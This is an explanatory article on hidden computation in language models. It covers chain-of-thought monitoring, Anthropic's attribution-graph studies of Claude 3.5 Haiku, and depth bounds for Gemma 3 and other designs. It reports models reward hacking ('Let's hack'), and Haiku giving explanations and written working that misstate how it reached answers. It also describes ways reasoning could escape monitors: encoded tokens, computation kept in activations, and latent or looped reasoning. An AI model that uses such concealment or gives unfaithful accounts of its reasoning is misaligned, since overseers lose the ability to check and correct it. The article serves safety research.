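# Hidden computation in language models and the design choices that allow or prevent it

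## Where a language model computes and who can see it

A large language model is a program that continues a passage of text by computing a probability for every possible next piece. A sampling step picks one piece and adds it to the passage, and the program repeats the process. The program computes with numbers internally, but users see only text. Hidden computation is work that affects the output but that a given observer cannot read from the text they see. How much is hidden depends partly on how engineers build the model and partly on what the provider, the company running it, chooses to display.

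Hidden computation matters because people now oversee language models largely by reading what they write. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, describes the typical arrangement in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). One AI model reviews another's actions and the reasoning text in which the second model plans them. If the second model leaves part of its computation out of that text, the reviewer can look for signs of it only in the actions.

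### One question through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls the standard architecture for language models. Suppose a user types "What is 17 × 24 + 9?" Software first splits the question into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Here there might be eight: "What", "is", "17", "×", "24", "+", "9" and "?". The model then turns each token into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so the question becomes eight lists, one for each position in the text.

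The lists then go through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer takes in eight lists and puts out eight revised ones, and it does so in two stages. The first is attention, which moves information between positions. At every position the layer computes three shorter lists: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at position i with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and turns the matches into weights aᵢⱼ that add up to one. It then mixes the values in those proportions:

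zᵢ = Σ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, summed over all positions j ≤ i

The condition j ≤ i means that a position can take in information only from itself and earlier positions. For example, the position of "24" can take in information about "17" and "×", but not the reverse. In the second stage, a small network transforms the numbers at each position separately. All the numbers that the layers produce are called the model's activations, or hidden states.

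After the last layer, the model converts the activations at the final position, the question mark, into a probability for each token in its vocabulary. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. This run from input to probabilities is one forward pass. The sampling step draws a token, the software appends it to the question, and the model runs again on nine tokens. The cycle repeats until the model produces a special token that marks the end of the text. If the first token it produces is "417", the model has done a multiplication and an addition in a single forward pass.

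The second pass can reuse work from the first. Since no position can draw on later ones, the keys and values of the first eight positions stay the same when a ninth is added. Providers therefore store them in the KV cache and compute only the new position, which uses them through attention. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) point out in *State over Tokens* that the cache carries no information beyond what the model would recompute by processing the same tokens again. However, the cache holds intermediate results from every layer that later positions use, and a person with only the text cannot tell what those results are.

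### The only way back to the early layers

Attention has a second restriction, and most of the argument about hidden computation depends on it. When layer 20 processes a new position, it reads the keys and values that layer 20 computed at earlier positions, but it cannot read what layer 30 computed there. In a diagram with layers stacked upwards and text running to the right, information inside the network can move up or right but never down. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) uses this picture to work out how long a chain of dependent steps can get before some of it has to appear as text.

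In a model with 40 layers, any chain of steps that stays within the activations passes through at most 40 layers, however long the prompt is. A longer prompt lets the model do more work in parallel, but it does not make the chain longer. A result from layer 40 gets back to layer 1 only if the sampling step turns it into a token and the software feeds that token in as input. If the model writes 100 tokens, the longest possible chain grows to about 4,000 layers, but it has to pass through a written token after every 40.

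A model loses much of the information in its activations when it reduces them to a single token. One choice among 50,000 tokens carries less than 16 bits, while the activations behind it are hundreds or thousands of numbers. Quanta Magazine's *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language* compares this loss to the definition lost in digitizing a photograph. Engineers who want more efficient models see this bottleneck as a defect, but it helps people supervise a model because it forces long computations through text they can read.

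### Chain of thought

If a model cannot compute 17 × 24 + 9 in one pass, it can write "17 × 24 = 408" and, on later passes, read 408 back as input and add 9. Text like this, written before the answer, is called a chain of thought (CoT). Researchers first obtained it by prompting models to work step by step, and found that accuracy rose. Developers now routinely train "reasoning models" to produce long chains of thought. In the simplest form of this training, the reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, so the model learns to write whatever helps it answer correctly.

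Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, likens the practice to jotting down one's working on a hard maths problem. Levy and colleagues think the comparison with a scratchpad flatters the model, since a person with a scratchpad also has a memory. They propose a different picture. Someone sits in a room with a problem on a whiteboard, and every ten seconds loses all memory of having been there. In each interval this person can read the board and add one word. Such a person would write down intermediate results, would leave out most of the mental arithmetic behind them, and might use abbreviations that nobody else could follow. In symbols, if Sₖ is the text after k steps and M is the model, then

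Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

where ⊕ means "add to the end". On this view the chain of thought holds what the next step needs. It was never a log of how the previous step went, and a reader who treats it as one will sometimes be wrong.

The same formula shows that a model does not go on working between messages. M is a function, and it computes only when software calls it. Once a reply ends, the model's parameters stay in memory and the provider may keep the KV cache for a while to speed up the next turn, but no forward pass runs. A chatbot that promises to think about a problem until tomorrow cannot do so unless the provider has built software that calls the model again. Examples of such software include a scheduler that calls the model every hour, an agent that keeps working after the user closes the window, and a job that condenses old conversations into notes. Each of these makes a series of further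 requests, with inputs and outputs that the provider can log even if the user never learns of them.

### Who can see what

A user sees the prompt, the displayed reply and perhaps a summary of the reasoning. The provider can log every token the model samples, displayed or not, and can record its activations. An interpretability researcher tries to work out what those activations represent. This requires access to the model's internals, which a provider's staff have for their own models and anyone has for a model with public parameters. A provider could store every activation from a conversation and still not know what the model computed, and any computation that researchers can't decode is hidden from everyone for now.

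There are three ways these observers can fail to learn how the model answered the arithmetic question. In the simplest case, the model answers "417" immediately, without writing any working. Neither the user nor the provider can tell from the text whether the model multiplied, recalled a memorized result or made an estimate that happened to be right. Only someone examining the activations might be able to find out.

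Alternatively, the model writes 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408 and 408 + 9 = 417, and the provider's software displays only the last number. The user still can't see the working, but the provider has it in its logs and could display it without changing the model.

Visible working can also mislead. Suppose the prompt included the answer, and the model copied it and then wrote out a tidy multiplication ending in 417. The user and the provider would both read a derivation that played no part in producing the result. The model might also write its working in a private code. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program that builds each number from the earlier ones could write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 instead, as long as it subtracted ten from each number when reading it back. A model that did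 the same would write 418 when it meant 408, and a reader would take this for a mistake. The example proves that such codes are possible but doesn't show whether any model uses one.

A provider can test for some hidden computation without looking inside the model. If someone changes 408 to 508 in the written working and the model still answers 417, the answer probably didn't depend on the written number.

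### The argument for reading the chain of thought

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, AISI and elsewhere, makes the best-known case for using a model's written reasoning as a safety tool. It starts with the harms that most worry the researchers, such as a model sabotaging its developer's work or copying itself to outside computers undetected. Such harms probably require planning, and planning requires working memory to store intermediate results and reuse them. In a transformer, a long enough chain of dependent steps has to use the written tokens for this, because there is no other path from late layers back to early ones. Models also tend to use words in their ordinary senses, because they learn to write from human text. A model planning something seriously harmful should therefore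 leave readable evidence of it at some point.

The architecture guarantees that some information passes through the text, but not that a person can understand it. Korbak and colleagues base their claim that people can understand it on training, and acknowledge that a model could in principle give its tokens meanings quite different from their usual ones. Levy and colleagues are more sceptical of the text as an explanation, but they also accept that training on natural language may push models towards using words the way people do. The two positions are closer than they look, because a partial account of the computation can be enough for a monitor to notice that something is wrong.

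Practical evidence suggests that monitors often get that much. Models caught exploiting flaws in their training tasks have written things like "Let's hack" in their reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring chains of thought can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that even a weak monitor does better when it can read the chain of thought, and that extra computing time then helps it more.

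This evidence does not show why the models wrote those things. Korbak and colleagues distinguish necessity, where a model cannot do the task without writing, from propensity, where it could but writes anyway. A monitor can count on the writing only if it is necessary, since a model could otherwise stop writing and still do the task. Korbak and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much of the success so far depends on necessity. They also acknowledge that a model might write the harmless part of its reasoning and do the incriminating part in activations, that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning, particularly once people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes work, and that the argument covers fewer tasks the more a model can do in its activations. "Long enough" therefore needs to be quantified, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues set out to do this with a measure called opaque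 serial depth.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak and colleagues also call the opportunity to monitor a model's written reasoning fragile, since ordinary development decisions could end it. More training that rewards only final answers may let the text drift away from legible English. Rewarding reasoning for looking good may teach a model to write presentable reasoning that has less to do with its decisions. Engineers may also adopt designs that pass results back to earlier layers without writing them out. A speaker discussing the paper called this last danger probably the most worrying. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry's own safety body, the Frontier Model Forum, also warns that technical and commercial pressures could end the opportunity.

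In 2025 Shibo Hao, who built one of the early models that reason without words, told Quanta Magazine that the leading companies were unlikely to adopt such techniques soon. By September 2026 the press was reporting that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra runs some of its layers repeatedly before producing each token, though Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, still treated this as rumour. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the position paper, responded in a post quoted by Reece (2026) in *Astra*. He called chain-of-thought monitoring "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction", and said the reasons were "not contingent on architecture changes". In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, AISI's Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) also report that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model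 are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

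## Computation inside single forward passes of Claude 3.5 Haiku

Even an ordinary transformer does some hidden computation whenever it answers a question without writing out its working. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, an early attempt to trace this computation inside a model, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) examined individual answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic had released this lightweight commercial model in October 2024. They found that it routinely combined intermediate results within a forward pass, even on tasks as easy as adding two numbers.

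### Building and testing an attribution graph

Activations are hard to interpret partly because a single neuron, one unit of the small network in each layer, often responds to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) addressed this by training a substitute, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of those small networks using many more units, called features. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features, but the training penalized it for using many at once, so only about 235 were active at a typical token. The researchers labeled features by looking at the passages of text that activated them most strongly. Some features responded to mentions of Texas, and others became active when the model was about to name a capital city.

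For each prompt, the researchers then drew an attribution graph, a diagram of how the active features contributed to the next token. An arrow from feature s to feature t has the weight

A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

where aₛ is how strongly s is active and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection between the two on that prompt. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input, so a researcher can start at the answer and work backwards to whatever contributed most. A full graph can have millions of arrows. Software therefore removes the less influential features, which cuts the number of nodes about tenfold, and researchers group similar ones by hand.

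The graph describes the substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, the researchers suppressed or strengthened a group of features in Haiku itself and let the forward pass continue. If the Texas features contribute to the answer "Austin", suppressing them should make that answer less likely. The researchers settled their labels and groupings before measuring these effects, and gave most weight to changes in what Haiku wrote.

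### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this by working out that the state is Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas, or by using a memorized association between Dallas and Austin. The graph contained both routes. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to favour "Austin", and there was also a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

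When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, those for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. To identify the features that represented California, they ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. They then returned to the Dallas sentence, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". Since the prompt still mentioned Dallas, the model must have been using the state as an intermediate step, which no one could have known from the answer "Austin" alone.

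Other groups have since rebuilt the method for models with public parameters, according to a review by Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen on the interpretability site Neuronpedia. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) note that the circuits for multi-step recall in Gemma-2 2B, a far smaller Google model, look similar to Claude's.

### Adding 36 and 59

Given "calc: 36+59=", Haiku produces 95 in one pass. It runs several calculations in parallel, rather than adding the last digits, carrying the one and then adding the tens, as schoolchildren learn to do. One path estimates the size of the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. Another path uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

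The feature for "6 plus 9" works like an entry in a memorized addition table. Ameisen and colleagues give a neat argument for why the model needs such entries. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is above zero. Let f(x, y) be this total when the model is adding x and y. Because each number makes its own separate contribution to the total,

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

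Suppose a feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, as a detector for "the sum is 5" should be. The left side is then positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive too, and the feature is also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A general detector for a sum therefore needs an intermediate step, so even an addition this small takes a short chain of dependent steps inside the forward pass.

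Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer to 98, which kept the tens digit but had the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, although the same logic predicts 92, so Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. Stronger evidence for separate paths is that interfering with the last digits left the size estimate mostly unchanged, and interfering with the size estimate did not change the last digits.

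The same table entry, the "6 plus 9" feature, was also active when the prompt didn't ask for a sum and the output showed only a year. In a list of academic references, Haiku had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year became 1998.

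Studies of other models have found related but different methods. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, describes work in which models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" instead of one step-by-step algorithm. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found largely independent circuits for the units, tens and hundreds, with carries apparently handled elsewhere. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) decoded carries, sums and individual digits from the activations of Llama 3 8B as the calculation moved through the layers. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) infers from wrong digits when a model has missed a carry or added one that wasn't there. Some models may therefore do something like carrying the one internally, so an explanation that is wrong about Haiku could be more accurate for them.

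### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

The rhyme experiment gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the newline, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise until the last word and only then look for a rhyme. The features also affected the words before the rhyme. For example, the "rabbit" features raised the probability of "like", which sets up the comparison.

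After the researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit" at the newline, Haiku wrote a line about "a powerful habit". They then injected features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. A newline contains almost no information for a reader, but later positions can use the activations there, just as they might use computation done at filler tokens such as dots. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Either the transcoder failed to capture some of these features, or Haiku does not always choose its rhyme in advance.

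Anthropic's later *Natural Language Autoencoders* used a different technique and found that Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model, also selected "rabbit" in advance. Outsiders cannot check either result directly because both models are proprietary, but several groups repeated the experiment on open models in 2026.

Hanna and Ameisen studied models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family with up to 14 billion parameters. They count something as planning only if an internal representation both causes a later word and shapes the words leading up to it. In a simple test, a model completes "Someone who handles financial records is" and has to anticipate "accountant" to choose "an" over "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model did this reliably, and suppressing its "accountant" features made it worse. The models did less well at planning rhyming couplets. When the researchers changed the rhyme features at the end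 of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words before it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words had.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, calling implicit planning a universal mechanism. When they altered activations at the end of the first line, both the rhyme and the words before it changed. They also took second lines out of their poems, deleted the last word and asked the model to supply it again. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the lines had been leading up to it.

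Part of the disagreement is about where the model stores the rhyme. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained simple classifiers on activations at the newline and could predict the coming rhyme in the largest model of each of three families. They then replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of completions switched to the new rhyme. Almost none did in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, because those models kept using the last word of the first line. Maar and colleagues intervened at whichever position had the largest effect, which could be that last word, so the two sets of results are compatible. Ma and Rui's results also show that finding information in a model's activations does not prove that the model uses it. Whether a model chooses a particular word at the line break, as Haiku did, seems to depend on which model it is as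 well as on its size.

### What the model wrote about its own addition

In a separate conversation, the Anthropic team asked Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word and then asked how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers traced the answer 95 in this conversation and found the same parallel paths as before.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests why Haiku's explanation of its arithmetic differed from the method it used. Haiku learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, and people usually describe carrying the one. It learned to do arithmetic separately, because training favoured whatever internal changes made its predictions more accurate, and nothing forced the explanation to match the method. The answer was right and the explanation described a valid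 way to reach it, so a reader of the conversation would have had no reason to suspect a mismatch.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares this problem to "choice blindness" in people. In experiments on choice blindness, participants picked the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters sometimes secretly swapped the photographs. Participants could then confidently explain a choice they had not made. The experimenters knew this only because they had recorded the original choice. For Haiku, the attribution graph serves as that independent record, although it is much less complete.

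The working a model writes before its answer can be misleading in the same way. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to compute a formula containing the cosine of 23,423, a value it cannot compute directly, and told it that a person had already got the answer 4. The formula multiplies the cosine by 5, and the graph showed the model working backwards from 4 to a cosine of 0.8. When the researchers suggested a different answer, the working changed to fit. On an easier problem involving the square root of 0.64, the model computed the square root of 64, as its text indicated, and ignored wrong hints.

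Some self-reports depend on what is happening inside the model. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that to establish this, the report must change when the internal state changes. A correct report isn't enough, since a model can call itself a transformer simply because it learned to do so. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), researchers disturbed a model's activations, asked the model whether and where they had done so, and identified internal components that affected its answers. But noticing a disturbance is much simpler than describing an algorithm. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) found that during training, faithful self-reports appeared long after a model had become good at the decisions it was reporting on. A model's skill at a task is therefore poor evidence that it can say how it does the task.

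### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even for those prompts the graphs capture only a small part of what the model did. In 2025, understanding the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human work.

The method takes as given which earlier positions the model attends to and does not explain why, which is a large omission. If Haiku correctly picks option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows little more than that the model copied the letter B from the correct option. It does not show how the model recognized that option as correct. The method also ignores inactive features, although a model may give an answer because something has switched off a feature that would have prevented it.

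The transcoder is imperfect too, so the researchers add "error nodes", which they cannot interpret, to make up the difference between its output and the model's. When they gave Haiku a request for malware in scrambled capital letters, nearly everything active on the request was an error node, so they could not trace why the model refused. Finding nothing suspicious is therefore weak evidence that the model is doing nothing suspicious. Lindsey and colleagues say their method would very likely miss computations that matter for safety.

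*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (ICML 2026) tested a transcoder on a toy model whose true circuits were known. The transcoder sometimes replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gave the same output, and the usual penalty for using many features encouraged this. There is preliminary evidence of similar distortions in real language models. The Texas step is fairly safe from this objection, because the swap changed Haiku's own answer. The number of steps in a graph is less reliable, because this kind of distortion would make hidden computation appear to take fewer steps than it does.

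## How long a silent computation can be in Gemma 3 and similar models

An attribution graph can show that Claude 3.5 Haiku used Texas as an intermediate step between Dallas and Austin, but not how many steps a model could take before it has to output a token. To find that limit, theorists work out the longest chain of dependent steps that fits into one forward pass, whatever the model has learned.

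Suppose a shell game has five cups, a player swaps two of them at a time, and after 1,000 swaps someone asks where each cup is. Following the swaps one by one takes 1,000 dependent steps. A team of helpers can instead work in parallel, with one combining swaps 1 and 2 into a single rearrangement while another combines swaps 3 and 4, and so on. In each later round, they combine the results in pairs. After ten rounds a single rearrangement remains, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The helpers do about as much work in total, but the longest chain of dependent steps is 10 instead of 1,000.

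A computation's width is the amount of work it can do in parallel, and its serial depth is the length of its longest chain of steps that each depend on the one before. A transformer is very wide because it works on every position of a text at once, but its number of layers limits its serial depth.

### Circuits of constant depth

Theorists study such limits with circuits, which are networks of gates that each compute a simple function, such as AND, OR or NOT, and pass the result to later gates. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. A problem belongs to the class TC⁰ if circuits can solve it with a depth that stays constant as the input length n grows and a size that grows no faster than a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. These circuits may also use majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs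 are 1. Without majority gates, the class shrinks to AC⁰, whose circuits cannot compute whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s.

A transformer with a fixed number of layers fits this description, because a circuit can imitate it layer by layer and longer text does not add layers. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains how the result depends on precision, the number of bits the model uses for each number it computes. A transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in TC⁰ if the precision grows with the logarithm of n, and only problems in AC⁰ if the precision stays constant.

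Real models use constant precision. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, give the example of Llama 2, whose number format has no number between 256 and 258, so the model cannot spread its attention evenly over 257 tokens.

TC⁰ includes multiplication, division and the addition of a long list of numbers, so the theory does not rule out computing 17 × 24 + 9, or much longer sums, in a single pass. The shell game is probably outside TC⁰. Combining n rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹, a class that contains TC⁰, and most theorists believe that some problems in NC¹ are not in TC⁰. If they are right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can follow the cups through arbitrarily many swaps. Nobody has proved this, and Kolaitis and Sengupta note that it is an open question even whether TC⁰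 equals P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

### What a chain of thought adds

Writing tokens removes this limit, because each written token goes back in at the first layer. Li and colleagues prove that a transformer that writes T tokens can imitate any circuit with T gates. In their construction, each token is the output of one gate, and the model computes it by looking up the gate's two inputs earlier in the text. The proof allows different parameters for each input length, but real models use the same parameters for every length.

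Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, ask how many written tokens are enough when a model uses the same parameters for all input lengths. If the number of tokens grows in proportion to the input, the model can follow any number of swaps. If the number can grow as any polynomial in the input length, the model can solve exactly the problems in P. These constructions assume an idealized model in which attention is split equally among the best-matching positions, precision grows with the logarithm of the text length, and the normalization step is slightly modified.

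A very short chain of thought adds almost nothing to what a model can compute. Li and colleagues explain that if the model writes only about log n tokens, the number of different texts it could write is polynomial in n. A circuit can therefore check them all in parallel and keep the consistent one, with almost no extra depth.

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on the shell game, with arbitrary rearrangements of five objects instead of single swaps. Even shallow models learned the task with a chain of thought, but without one, accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, the same as guessing a number from one to five. To test whether the chain of thought helped only because its intermediate answers gave the models more to learn from, they trained another set of models to predict those answers without reading them back. Those models did not learn the task well either.

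### How far a fixed number of layers goes

All of these theorems concern inputs that grow without limit. For an input of realistic length, a fixed number of layers may be plenty. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, turn the helpers' method into a transformer and show that

4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

layers are enough to combine n rearrangements, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. That makes 29 layers for 64 rearrangements and 77 layers for 262,144. (Their introduction gives limits of 107 for a 32-layer model and 440,000 for an 80-layer one, about twice what their own corollary yields.) An 80-layer model such as Llama 3.1 70B therefore has enough depth, in principle, for a longer shell game than anyone would type, and it would not have to write down a single intermediate position.

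Adding width helps much less than adding depth. The same paper proves that a model with a fixed number of layers stays within TC⁰ even if its width grows as a polynomial in n. To test whether trained models behave this way, the researchers trained transformers on 100 million sequences of rearrangements and recorded how far into a sequence each model stayed at least 95% accurate. Every 4.8 extra layers doubled that length. By their fitted line, going from 6 layers to 24 raised the length from about 23 rearrangements to about 313. Doubling the width of a 6-layer model added only about seven rearrangements, so an eightfold increase in width raised the length from about 9 to about 30.

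Models trained on this kind of task also seem to learn the helpers' method on their own. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) found two mechanisms in such models. Some models combined rearrangements in a way that resembles the pairwise method. Others first checked whether the total rearrangement was odd or even, which is easy to compute and rules out some of the final positions, and then combined rearrangements to decide among the rest.

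Engineers can add width without adding parameters by padding the input with blank tokens, a form of the filler tokens covered in a later section. They can also add depth by looping, which means running the same layers several times. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, work out what each can achieve, again with idealized attention. With a polynomial number of blank tokens, a transformer can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. For an input of n tokens, nᵏ blanks are enough to store one intermediate result for every combination of k positions. *Looped Transformers* (2026) describes padding as extra workspace and looping as extra sequential depth.

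If the model also repeats its layers about log n times, it can solve the shell game for any number of swaps and tell whether two points in a large network are connected. With more loops it can solve more problems, up to the class NC, which contains the problems that a polynomial number of processors can solve in time that grows only as a power of log n. A long chain of thought is still more powerful than padding and looping together, unless NC equals P.

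The safety argument depends on which tasks allow a shortcut like the helpers' method. Tracking rearranged cups allows one, because the helpers can combine neighbouring rearrangements before they know where the cups started. Theorists know of no such shortcut for computing the output of an arbitrary circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a more worrying example, planning in a Markov decision process, which is a standard model of choosing actions whose outcomes are partly random. Under widely believed conjectures, no shallow circuit can solve that problem in general. This supports the claim that a model must write while it plans, but only for the hardest cases of large problems. Finding a particular harmful plan might be an easy case.

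### Counting the steps in Gemma 3

The class TC⁰ does not distinguish a 26-layer model from a 62-layer one, because both depths are constants. Brown-Cohen and colleagues developed a measure, opaque serial depth, that gives a number for each model.

They first define the depth of a neural network as the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. Each gate may do one simple operation, such as addition or multiplication, on at most two numbers. The size of the circuit may grow only as a polynomial in the number of parameters, since otherwise a huge lookup table would make any function look shallow. They then mark some points in the computation as interpretable and define opaque serial depth as the greatest depth between one marked point and the next. In an ordinary transformer the marked points are the tokens, so opaque serial depth is the depth of a single forward pass.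 Writing more tokens increases it only slightly, through the length of the text.

Nobody can find the shallowest circuit for a real model, but any circuit that does the job gives an upper bound. Most of the depth comes from sums. Adding up 1,152 numbers in pairs takes 11 rounds, and a layer contains many such sums one after another. In Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model that the researchers analysed in Google's open Gemma 3 family, most layers come to 169 steps each. They calculated these bounds by hand, for the longest text that each model accepts:

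| Model | Layers | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Text length affects depth even less. For Gemma 3 1B, the bound is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, so doubling T adds eight steps.

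The researchers also released a program that computes a bound on depth within seconds, although its results for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than those worked out by hand. The program gave a depth of 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B and 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many alternative sub-networks. The mixture-of-experts model had 91 billion parameters, about 11 billion of them active for any one token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that mixture-of-experts designs probably have less depth than ordinary ones that use a similar amount of computation. The comparison is loose, however, because the mixture-of-experts model had 28 layers against Gemma's 48. It also processed 512 tokens instead of 128,000, but by the hand calculation that accounts for only 128 steps of the difference.

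Differences between architectures can be far larger. In the next table, L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens, D the number of activations at each position, and C the number of reasoning steps. Each entry shows how the upper bound grows.

| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Transformer with a written chain of thought | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network, which carries a state from token to token within a layer | (L + T) × log D |
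| Latent reasoning, which feeds final activations back into the first layer | C × L × (log T + log D) |
| Text diffusion, which revises a whole draft repeatedly, if every draft counts as interpretable | One forward pass |
| Lasting memory made of activations | No limit in terms of L, T and D |

The last row has no limit because a model could read an item from memory, work on it, store the result and repeat this over any number of conversations. The entry for text diffusion holds only if its stated condition is met. A reader who sees "The answer is 8" in one draft and "The answer is 7" in the next can tell that the model changed its answer, but not why.

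### Redwood's stricter rule for what counts as readable

Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave it to the user to decide which points are interpretable. They suggest checking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from what appears there, or considering what training rewarded at that point. Companies could answer such questions in ways that suit them. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, has therefore proposed a fixed standard, which it calls NLS depth (for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth). A point in the computation breaks an opaque chain only if it meets three conditions:

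- Training on material that people can understand, such as text, code or images, first taught the model to produce its outputs there.
- Those outputs consist only of tokens that got their meaning from that training. This excludes raw activations, blends of several tokens and newly invented symbols.
- Developers have not altered the model so that it treats the tokens as some other kind of data, for example by training it to pack its activations into text.

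Redwood adds that training must not pass error signals backwards through the tokens, though it thinks this follows from the other conditions.

A model's NLS depth stays the same even if ordinary reinforcement learning turns its chain of thought into gibberish. Redwood accepts this because it wants a number that a company can work out from a design before training starts. A low NLS depth therefore means that long computations have to pass through tokens that began as human language, though people may no longer be able to follow them.

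Redwood also counts steps differently. Its gates can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, so one gate can multiply two activations by their weights and add the products. Gemma 3 1B has 1,954 steps by this method and 4,490 by the other. Both methods are valid, but their results are not comparable.

For a standard transformer, Redwood gives an approximate formula:

NLS depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ hidden size⌉ + ⌈log₂ context length⌉ + 17)

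The hidden size is the number of activations at each position, and the context length is the number of tokens the model can take in. For Gemma 3 1B this gives 1,976, close to the detailed count. Now take an imaginary model with 60 layers, a hidden size of 8,192 (2¹³) and a context length of 131,072 (2¹⁷):

60 × (4 × 13 + 17 + 17) = 60 × 86 = 5,160

Doubling the context length would add 60 steps to the total of 5,160, and doubling the hidden size would add 240. Running all the layers twice before each token would double the total to 10,320. A thousand steps of written reasoning would leave it at 5,160, but 1,000 latent steps, in which the model feeds its activations back without writing anything, would raise it to 5,160,000.

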